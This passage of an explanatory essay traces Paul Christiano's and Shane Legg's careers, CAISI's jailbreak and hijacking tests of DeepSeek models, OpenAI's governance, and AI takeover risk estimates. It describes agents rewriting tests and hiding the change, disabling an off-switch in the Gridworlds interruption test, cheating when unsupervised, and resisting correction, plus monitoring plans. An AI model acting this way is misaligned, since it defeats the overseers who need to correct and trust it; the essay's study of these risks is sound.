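CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate claims made by the Chinese Communist Party as the other models did. All of these models are also now out of date.

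The January 2025 study had helped a company understand its own product. The hijacking test continued that work, but the agency used it to advise customers against buying a competitor's product. Because the agency has to promote American models as well as assess foreign ones, it has a stake in what it finds, and the results that others can check deserve more weight. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models for free and repeat the jailbreak test, and the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for small choices in method to explain much of it. The comparison of costs depends more on which models and tasks the testers picked.

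The centre has continued to test Chinese models. It says on the NIST page that it has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

A lack of money has limited how much the institute can do. Congress gave NIST up to $10 million to start it in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* praises the quality of CAISI's work but describes its funding as precarious and its budget as about a tenth of its British counterpart's.

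### Three directors in 2026

In early 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI. Burns was the first author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment, and as a doctoral student he had written a well-known paper on extracting latent knowledge from language models, the problem that Christiano's nonprofit had set out to solve. Before he had finished the formalities of joining, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns and told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Burns had just come from Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. That dispute may well be why he was replaced, but no one has confirmed it.

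Fall resigned in July, after three months. The department made Arvind Raman acting director and expected to name a permanent one within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A department official claimed that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, though the department hadn't mentioned this in April when it presented him as the leader CAISI needed. Raman was already director of NIST, having been sworn in on 30 June after serving as dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026).

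By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the new name doesn't mean the centre now studies only systems smarter than people.

The White House was also taking more control. Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, about when Fall started the job. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

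Raman therefore seems to be formally the centre's head, since there is no sign that the department has named anyone else, but Kratsios and Cairncross have much of the real authority. This matters more than it did in 2024 because the centre now has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before companies deploy them.

### From head of safety to adviser

Christiano stayed through the change of president and the AI Safety Institute's renaming as CAISI in June 2025, but later stepped back from running the technical work. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) gives his title in April 2024 as head of AI safety. On his website, Christiano calls himself a former technical lead of both the AI Safety Institute and CAISI, so he was still leading after the renaming. By 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation was calling him a senior technical adviser at CAISI.

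The change probably came before August 2026, when he announced his return to ARC as executive director. A MATS biography lists him as a technical adviser at CAISI but says he previously ran ARC. Financial News (2026) reported that he had left CAISI and was advising a different safety office in the Commerce Department, which looks like a misunderstanding of the same change.

### What Christiano brought to the institute

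Christiano brought experience in testing models, and the institute worked much as ARC's evaluation team had with GPT-4. The institute found that attacks designed for a specific model succeeded seven times as often as ready-made ones. This fits a lesson ARC had already drawn, that a model's first failure proves little.

Yet the institute could have learned most of this without him. AgentDojo and the 40 hacking challenges came from other researchers and were free to use. METR had published its methods, and the British institute had its own tests and far more money. The reports were published under the institutes' names and don't show who designed what. Financial News credits Christiano with designing and running the government's tests, but that is close to his official job description, so it isn't strong independent evidence. The 2024 reports also had no separate section on ARC's most distinctive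 question, whether a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

Christiano most likely saved the US AI Safety Institute time. It published a serious test seven months after he arrived, even though it had a small budget and few of its leaders had his kind of experience. Without him, it would probably have relied more on its British counterpart, at least at first.

Christiano had two advantages in government that he had lacked at ARC. OpenAI could have stopped inviting a small nonprofit to test its models with few consequences, but breaking a signed agreement with the Commerce Department would have been more awkward. The institute could also call on other agencies for secret knowledge about weapons, which no private tester could get. These advantages belonged to the office and stayed there when he became an adviser. Since joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, he has recused himself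 from all model evaluations, so the government can no longer use his experience for the work it hired him to do.

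## Paul Christiano returns to OpenAI as a board member

OpenAI announced on 9 September 2026 that Paul Christiano was returning, more than five years after he left. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee, rather than the alignment team he once ran. In a statement the same day, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

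Christiano is a voting director of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and a non-voting observer on the board of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, but Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards as a director. His observer status matters because nearly the same people sat on both boards in late 2025, and the nonprofit had to add a director who was not on the company's board, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Christiano meets that requirement only because he is an observer at the company. The Foundation linked his appointment to the commitments OpenAI made at that time, but did not say whether he fills that seat.

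### What the committee can do

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the nonprofit into a minority shareholder that would support health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had authority over OpenAI because it was a charity, and they rejected most of this plan. The restructuring they accepted in October 2025 came with 20 requirements. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original proposal, explained the main ones to 80,000 Hours:

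- On safety and security, the company must put its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, ahead of profit. It doesn't have to do so on anything else.
- The Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, and can halt the release of a model that would otherwise be allowed to go ahead.
- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them, although two-thirds of the other investors can dismiss them too.
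- The attorneys general meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year. They get 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight, and they can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreements.

OpenAI now has the kind of veto over launches that Dario Amodei asked for before he left, and that the trust at his own company, Anthropic, lacks. The restructuring also kept the charter clause he had tried to protect, which is about helping a rival that is close to AGI.

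The committee no longer just makes recommendations. OpenAI still listed Sam Altman as a member in August 2024, but he was no longer on it by November 2025. Its four members then were Zico Kolter, the chair and a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, who founded the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Christiano is the fifth member if nobody else has joined or left since.

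Whitmer was concerned that the committee's members were part-time volunteers with no permanent staff of their own, and he wasn't sure they would have the nerve to block a product worth billions. Christiano helps with the lack of staff, because he has trained and tested frontier models and can judge a technical argument without relying on the company to explain it. But he also runs ARC and advises the government, so he can't replace a full-time staff.

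Whitmer also thought the public had lost something important. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the whole company and would have governed AGI for everyone's benefit. Now the company can sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than three weeks after Christiano joined, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar."

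The delay shows that OpenAI was willing to hold a model back, but it's weak evidence about the committee's role. The company attributed the delay to its researchers' concerns, and its head of safety systems explained the decision. The committee may have pushed for the delay, approved it or had no need to act. OpenAI also had reason to look careful, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

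### Why he thinks people could soon lose control

In his statement, Christiano's argument starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of it within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take several months to several years. After that, better algorithms would give a company more and better automated researchers, which could then find even better algorithms.

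Whether progress then speeds up depends on how fast the research gets harder. Suppose it takes six months to double the efficiency of the algorithms, after which the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, they will finish it in four and a half months, and progress accelerates. If it takes three times as much work, they will need nine months, and progress slows. They may also have to wait for chips to run their experiments on.

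Christiano calls the evidence on this very uncertain, but he thinks the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. If so, six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than all the years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in June 2017, the same month as the human-preferences paper, so this would mean more than nine years of progress at no less than 18 times the average pace. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

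He is also concerned about the goals such systems would have. An agent trained to maximize reward may learn a goal that merely coincides with reward during training. For example, a programming agent rewarded when its code passes a set of tests might learn to pursue the passing grade itself. It could then achieve that goal by rewriting the tests and hiding the change from anyone who might reverse it. A much more capable agent could protect its reward by acquiring resources or preventing people from correcting it.

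Christiano's evidence for this comes from recent incidents. Gibbs's *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026) reports that Christiano discussed the hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in a lecture that November. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) attributes the hack to OpenAI and reports that METR published the first independent audit of it in August.

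Christiano is therefore warning about the family of methods he helped develop. His argument applies to any source of reward, including human feedback and automatic tests. The robot hand had the same underlying fault in 2017, but the researchers could see what it was doing and change the image used to judge it. Christiano expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence with this fault, and that most people could die.

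In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano may have seen the problem early, or he may be fitting new events to an old theory. The incidents support his claim that reward can lead agents into serious misbehaviour. His timing is much harder to check because it depends on a feedback loop that nobody has yet seen running at full strength.

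### Why he joined anyway

Christiano wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He thinks an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries, but that a developer can do a lot by itself, such as slowing down when necessary, publishing evidence about the dangers and working towards common standards. He did not want his appointment to be taken as an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked people to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

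In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, Wilkins (2026) asked why someone who believed these things wasn't ripping the wires out of the walls. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, Dellinger (2026) was more measured, but he too expected more than warnings and promises of better oversight. He also pointed out that some researchers raising the alarm work for nonprofits, which can use urgency to raise money.

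Christiano's reasoning resembles Amodei's defence of Anthropic, but acting on it does less harm, because he didn't start another competitor or bring OpenAI a new way to build models. He did bring his reputation, which benefits OpenAI whether or not he calls his appointment an endorsement. He can reasonably stay as long as the committee has a real chance of stopping something dangerous. If it never uses its power, his presence will mostly make OpenAI look safer than it is.

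### From 4% to "more like a 10% risk"

In a footnote to his September statement, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these as subjective beliefs, meant to show roughly how big he thinks the problem is. If the risk stayed at 4% every year, the total over three years would be

1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%

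His 15% is higher, so he expected the second and third years to be more dangerous than the first, at nearly 6% each.

He sounded more alarmed two months later. On 9 November he gave the first of three public lectures in Toronto, in a series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* gives the programme). A week later he appeared on a podcast, Dwarkesh Patel's *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (2026). His estimates cover different periods and depend on different assumptions:

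| Date | Event | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| 9 September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | Developers go as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| 16 November | AI takeover | One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
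| 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| 16 November | Someone builds superintelligence | One year | Development does not slow | About one in three |

The first five rows probably describe nearly the same event. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano, in Toronto, defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would do no better than one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover by his definition could also leave everyone alive and powerless.

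Christiano's podcast figure, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk," is a rough statement about size. His earlier 4% arguably fits it, because 4% is proportionally closer to 10% (2.5 times as large) than to 1% (a quarter as large). This figure alone therefore doesn't prove that his estimate more than doubled in two months.

His other remarks suggest that it did rise. He told Patel that the risk had become "pretty severe" even over the next 6 to 12 months. To explain his change of view, he mentioned the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, according to Constantin. He also cited findings by METR, which Patel summarised as a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

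Christiano's coin-flip estimate applies only if developers build as quickly as they can, which he hopes governments will prevent, so it doesn't mean that his overall estimate rose from 15% to 50%. Both figures could hold if he thought all-out development had at most a 30% chance of happening. But he added in Toronto that the risk remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic government action, which is hard to reconcile with a low figure for the other cases.

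Some reporters left out these conditions. Wilkins changed the timeframe for the 50% chance from three years to "the next year or so". He also reported that Christiano gave a 20% chance that within a year his listeners would be dead, enslaved or unable to live normally. Dellinger attributes those words to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris's figure also includes harm from wars and biological weapons, as well as from a takeover.

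In his most widely quoted sentence, Christiano said that an AI accident is the most likely reason most people in the room will die. This means that such an accident is likelier to kill them than heart disease, cancer or any other single cause, though it is easy to misread as a claim that they will probably die that way.

### The case for pausing work on algorithms

On the podcast, Christiano proposed that AI companies stop improving their methods for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and for reinforcement learning until their security is better. He worries that a company may later need to slow down, perhaps because its models have started to behave alarmingly during an intelligence explosion. If China or someone else has stolen its models or methods by then, the company will be afraid to slow down because the thief can carry on. This worries him more than the possibility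 that the next algorithm will be dangerous in itself.

Algorithms are far easier to steal than a building full of chips, so each algorithmic improvement that a company can't protect makes a later slowdown harder. Christiano told Patel that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently had "extremely unsophisticated actors" inside their systems. Professional spies could presumably do better, but even these intruders got into Slack or OpenAI's shared code, according to Constantin, with enough access to take most of the work on algorithms.

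The proposal should appeal even to people who doubt that AI will try to take over, because anyone who wants the United States to stay ahead of China has a reason to stop producing secrets that China can steal. But Christiano expects the security work to take at least several months, and possibly 6 to 12. Companies that don't join the pause would keep working during that time and might find the same improvements without stealing anything.

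Christiano admits that few people share his view. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he didn't tell Patel where anyone at either company stood. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, so outsiders can't tell whether he has asked the committee to act on the idea.

It's uncertain whether the committee could restrict research. Its clearest power is to halt releases, but the intelligence explosion Christiano fears would happen inside a company, before any release. The committee can also require precautions, and Rob Wiblin suggested in his conversation with Whitmer that its members may be free to decide what counts as safety and security. They could perhaps use that freedom to restrict research, but their authority to do so would be much less certain than their authority to block a product.

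Even a successful pause would not solve the alignment problem. Patel summarises Christiano as saying that better grading and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The main hope is that AI systems will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion. Jan Leike has the same hope for his automated researchers, though he is more optimistic.

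### Two jobs at once

Christiano remained an adviser at CAISI but is recused from all model evaluations, not only OpenAI's. A bad result for Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI, so a director of OpenAI's nonprofit should not help evaluate their models.

Recusal limits what Christiano does for the government, but in more than two years there he may have learned about the unreleased models of OpenAI's competitors, and he now helps oversee OpenAI. He can presumably still advise the government on general matters such as how to secure a laboratory. Such advice affects OpenAI too, and whether it counts as "OpenAI-related" depends on how strictly he and the government interpret the phrase.

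Financial News, drawing partly on the Financial Times, reported suspicions that AI companies were hiring officials to influence regulation. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, had joined OpenAI in July. Anthropic had recruited Chris Liddell, a former White House deputy chief of staff, as a director, and former British prime minister Rishi Sunak as an adviser. Most officials who join AI companies leave the government first, but Christiano kept his government job, so the public has to rely on his recusals while he does both.

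Christiano's other connections make him a less obvious lobbyist for OpenAI. He was a trustee of Anthropic until 2024, and Financial News reports that he and Amodei lived together in the mid-2010s. The Commerce Department doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the criticism. The September announcement is still the clearest evidence that he holds the government post. Axios wrote that he "served" as an adviser, which could suggest he had left, but the Foundation used the present tense and explained the recusals.

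### The October dismissals

A reader who commented on Christiano's September statement suggested that good oversight would need, among other things, independent access to evidence and protection for employees who disagree. Both were tested a month after Christiano's appointment, when OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

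OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns or for speaking out.

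It isn't clear what part, if any, the committee played. A company can have good reasons to control how its staff share secrets, particularly if its security is as weak as Christiano believes. But the committee has no large staff and has to learn about problems from OpenAI's employees and from outside evaluators such as METR. The 2025 agreements give the nonprofit access to those employees, but that access is much less useful if the employees are afraid to speak. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

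## Shane Legg and Miljan Martic stay at DeepMind

As far as anyone has reported, Shane Legg and Miljan Martic still work at DeepMind, where they worked when they wrote the 2017 paper. Legg co-founded the company and is now one of its most senior scientists, while Martic has a much lower profile. Legg was worried about AGI at least as early as Amodei and Christiano, but he has worked on the problem inside Google.

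### A founder's position

Legg started DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a conversation at Stanford, Hassabis recalled that their business plan, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, confused investors (McDowell, 2026). AGI was still an eccentric ambition. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes Hassabis faltering just before he said the term in a talk that August.

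Legg (2023), in *System Two Safety*, told an audience of researchers that he had been thinking about AGI safety for about 20 years, since well before he finished his doctorate. He said a safe AGI should be at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person, which he considered a minimum standard. He wanted an AGI to use slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists call "system two", to consider the ethics of its actions. He called this the obvious approach and invited his listeners to tell him why it was a terrible idea.

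Legg's formal standing has risen since Google bought DeepMind. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines* that they had argued for years that people should take AI safety seriously, and Legg signed that essay simply as an AI researcher. He is now Chief AGI Scientist and leads the AGI Safety Council, which analyses risks from AGI and recommends precautions. It has less power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the laboratory's research and projects against its AI principles, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

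### AI Safety Gridworlds

Legg, Martic and Leike did much of their early safety work together. Five months after the human-preferences paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), with Legg as last author, introduced a set of small test environments. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A second score, which the agent never sees, measures how well it did what the designers really wanted.

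One environment tests whether an agent will let people switch it off. The direct route to the goal goes through a corridor with an interruption square. Half the time, that square holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by making a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. The direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test. An uninterrupted agent therefore scores 42 without the button and 38 with it. An interrupted agent scores −100, so the direct route is worth on average

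½ × 42 + ½ × (−100) = −29

An agent that only maximizes reward should press the button, which guarantees a reward of 38. The designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so the hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption. The direct route scores four points higher than pressing the button on that measure.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored it because of how it learns, not out of caution. It estimates how good a move would be if the agent could follow its best plan afterwards. When an interruption replaced the agent's move with a different one, Rainbow learned from the replacement, so the interruption never lowered its estimate for trying to walk on. The researchers had to alter their code slightly to ensure this.

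In four other environments, both algorithms collected plenty of reward but did badly on the hidden score. They took a forbidden shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. In a boat race, they moved back and forth over one rewarded square instead of completing laps. They pushed a box into a spot where nobody could get it back. When their job was to water tomatoes, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered.

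Leike and colleagues defended the seemingly unfair practice of judging an agent by a score it can't see, arguing that real instructions are often incomplete too. They added that an agent has an incentive to overcome weaknesses that reduce its reward but not to correct a faulty reward, so they thought faulty rewards should probably have priority in safety research. As one remedy, they suggested learning the reward from people, as in the human-preferences paper, and teaching the agent that disabling any off switch is bad. They accepted that this might not help with the bucket.

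Researchers still use the tests. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted them to text and gave them to language models that are now at least a generation out of date. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares even after describing this behavior in its reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed its laps. It also scored well on the off-switch test, but only because it mistook the interruption square for an object to pick up and walked into it.

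Çağatan and Zhao hadn't told the models what the goal was, which might explain some of the failures. When they told another version of Qwen to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still far below the 48 that the Thinking version reached without being told. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward, that reward went up, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

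### Martic's later papers

Martic was second author of the gridworlds paper and co-wrote the 2018 plan for extending reward models. In December 2018 he was first author of a paper, written with Leike, Legg and others, on splitting a neural network between several parties so that none of them could use it alone. In 2021 he and Legg helped write a DeepMind paper on working out the causes of an agent's behaviour. He is not an author of DeepMind's main 2022 paper on human feedback for chatbots or its 2025 safety plan.

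There seems to be no reliable public account of Martic's current job, and author lists don't show it. The main reason to think he is still at Google DeepMind is that nobody has reported a move.

### Human feedback after Leike

DeepMind continued to work on human feedback after Leike left for OpenAI in January 2021. Twenty months later, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presented Sparrow, a chatbot based on DeepMind's Chinchilla model. None of the paper's 34 authors had worked on the 2017 paper. The last author listed was Geoffrey Irving, who, like Leike, specialized in human feedback. He had come to DeepMind from OpenAI, where his departure left Christiano managing the alignment team.

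Sparrow had to follow 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Its training took two kinds of human judgment:

1. In ordinary conversations, people chose the best of several replies, and a reward model learned to predict their choices.
2. In other conversations, people received one rule and tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it. They then reported whether it had, and a second model learned to predict violations.

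The reinforcement-learning stage added the two scores and applied the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Sparrow could also search Google and show people the passage it had relied on. This helped the judges somewhat, though much less than Leike's recursive scheme was meant to.

People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. A web page can support a false claim, so some of the authors checked a hundred conversations themselves and judged around 80% of the answers true or mostly true. These figures are for a version that generated eight replies and used the reward models to choose one.

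Training didn't help with five of the rules, which covered stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these to protect the people doing the work, and Sparrow often found convincing web pages supporting a bad answer. When people looked for any harm rather than a breach of one rule, at least 19 of their 566 conversations revealed a kind of harm that no specific rule covered. But people with one rule to attack were better at finding breaches of it, so the two approaches complement each other.

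OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the Sparrow paper, while Sparrow remained a research system. DeepMind had the method and a capable model, so a lack of expertise in human feedback can't explain why OpenAI reached the public first. Glaese and colleagues thought their rules needed much more work before anyone used them in a product.

Google later used the method in its products. Its technical report on the first Gemini models, published in December 2023, describes much the same stages OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. By then, every leading laboratory was doing something similar.

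### The safety plan of 2025

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent AI from seriously harming humanity. Legg is one of 30 authors. They were planning for AI that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they divided the risks into four groups:

| Risk | What goes wrong | How the plan deals with it |
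|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user gets the AI to cause harm, for example by attacking a power grid | Tests for dangerous abilities, then security, monitoring and limits on access |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend | Two lines of defence |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line | Left to ordinary safety engineering |
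| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems cause harm together, with no single one at fault | Left mainly to new norms and institutions |

The categories can overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights. DeepMind applies the part about misuse through its safety framework.

The first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model that doesn't have bad goals. Shah and colleagues want to use AI to help people judge a model's work, train the model on those better judgments, and work out which situations need such judgments most. Leike, Legg and Martic had proposed something close to this in 2018, and DeepMind kept working on it without Leike.

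The second line of defense is designed on the assumption that the first has failed. The company treats the model like an employee who may be working for someone else, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. In a post that Legg co-wrote, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that if a monitor can't tell whether an action is safe, it should block the action or flag it for review. Like Leike in 2023, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping such checks separate from training.

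The plan rests on four assumptions about how AGI will develop:

- AI won't stop at human level, so people will need other AI systems to help supervise it.
- Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so DeepMind favours precautions that it can quickly add to current training methods.
- AI may automate research and accelerate its own progress, so it may also have to do more of the safety work.
- General ability won't jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, so researchers can test each generation and correct the plan as they go.

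The last assumption matters most, and it is in tension with the third. Shah and colleagues reconcile them by assuming that progress is gradual relative to the amount of computing and research, not calendar time. Suppose ten modest steps separate today's models from a dangerous one. If each step takes a year, researchers have ten years to learn from them, but if automated research cuts each step to a month, they have ten months. Individual skills can also improve suddenly while overall progress is smooth, as GPT-3's arithmetic did. The plan leaves new risks from superintelligence for later work, which may have to start soon if the third assumption is right.

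Legg presented the paper as a starting point for discussion. He told Axios (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025) that there was no single fix but there were still things people could do, and that AGI "can and should be regulated."

### The DeepMind Institute and Legg's forecasts

On 16 September 2026, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its effects on society. Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that Legg is managing editor and one of three directors, with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The institute tells readers not to take its essays as Google's official view.

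In one of the institute's first essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who both worked on the 2025 plan, argued for keeping AI systems' reasoning readable so that people can check it for deception. They found a worrying decline in the transparency of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and thought regulation could help, because competition may discourage companies from keeping their models readable. Their argument is serious, but criticising a competitor's model does Google no harm, so an equally blunt essay about Gemini would be better evidence of the institute's independence.

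At the launch, Legg told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not get ahead of safety controls. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Legg called Amodei's proposal to slow, but not pause, the release of frontier models "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". His support was cautious and didn't commit Google to anything.

Legg also disagreed with people who said AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had announced the "AGI era" after GPT-6 Astra's release, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed. Legg was impressed by the model but didn't think it met OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires AI to do most economically valuable cognitive work. He kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview.

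Minimal AGI is a fairly low bar. In his 2023 talk, Legg defined AGI as an agent that can at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. The DeepMind Institute's definition is more demanding because it requires all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. The 2025 plan's target of beating 99% of skilled adults is also well above what a typical person can do. Quoting Legg's 2028 date for minimal AGI as the date for either of these more capable systems makes his forecast sound more aggressive than it is.

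Legg's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive has hardly changed in 15 years. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that it had a mean of 2028. Very few people took that date seriously then, and recent progress has made it look like a good guess. But an even-odds forecast is hard to prove wrong, because it also allows a 50% chance that human-level AI won't arrive by the end of 2028.

### Staying compared with leaving

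The clearest benefit of staying was continuity. Legg, Victoria Krakovna and Tom Everitt co-wrote both the gridworlds paper and the 2025 plan, so the same core group worked on the problem at one laboratory for more than seven years. OpenAI lost its safety leaders around the turn of 2021 and again in 2024. DeepMind also lost people, including Leike, but it did not have to restart its safety work.

Staying also gave Legg access to large models, Google's chips and the people who make decisions, without his having to raise money. Amodei had to find investors and then customers, and Christiano's nonprofit depended on OpenAI for access to GPT-4. But it is hard to identify a decision about a Google model that Legg changed. His council's advice is mostly internal, so outsiders can't easily judge how much influence he has had.

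By staying at DeepMind, Legg and Martic gave up independence from Google. DeepMind's founders had negotiated for years for a legal structure that would give them more freedom from Google. In May 2021, the month Anthropic launched, the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had ended that year without an agreement. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, forming what Google DeepMind calls "a single, focused team" under Hassabis.

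In August 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory day to day and oversees Gemini, answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind for many years and co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so an insider still runs the laboratory. But Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, no longer manages it, and Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late at the time, which is unlikely to have made anyone at Google more willing to accept delays.

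Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day after 27 years to start a public benefit corporation. Nolan reports that Dean said a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest. That freedom may not last, since Anthropic is now a public company too. But Anthropic's founders kept voting control, and Legg has no comparable power at Alphabet.

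As chief executive, Amodei could announce Anthropic's pause in releases at the end of November. Legg, who had said ten weeks earlier that slower releases were worth considering, would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu and Pichai to pause releases at DeepMind.

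## Whether the people or the publications carried the methods

Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all trained models with RLHF or a method that grew out of it, even though none of the paper's six authors appears to have worked at any of them. This suggests that laboratories could adopt RLHF without hiring any of the six, but hiring one might have let them adopt it sooner.

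### Laboratories without any of the six

Meta described its version in July 2023 in *Llama 2* (2023). Its annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two replies and marked how much better it was. They made 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had released to the public. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It took the penalty from the InstructGPT paper and added a margin, m, which is larger when the annotator had a strong preference:

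L = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)))]

If the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when one reply was clearly better. Meta found that this made its helpfulness model more accurate.

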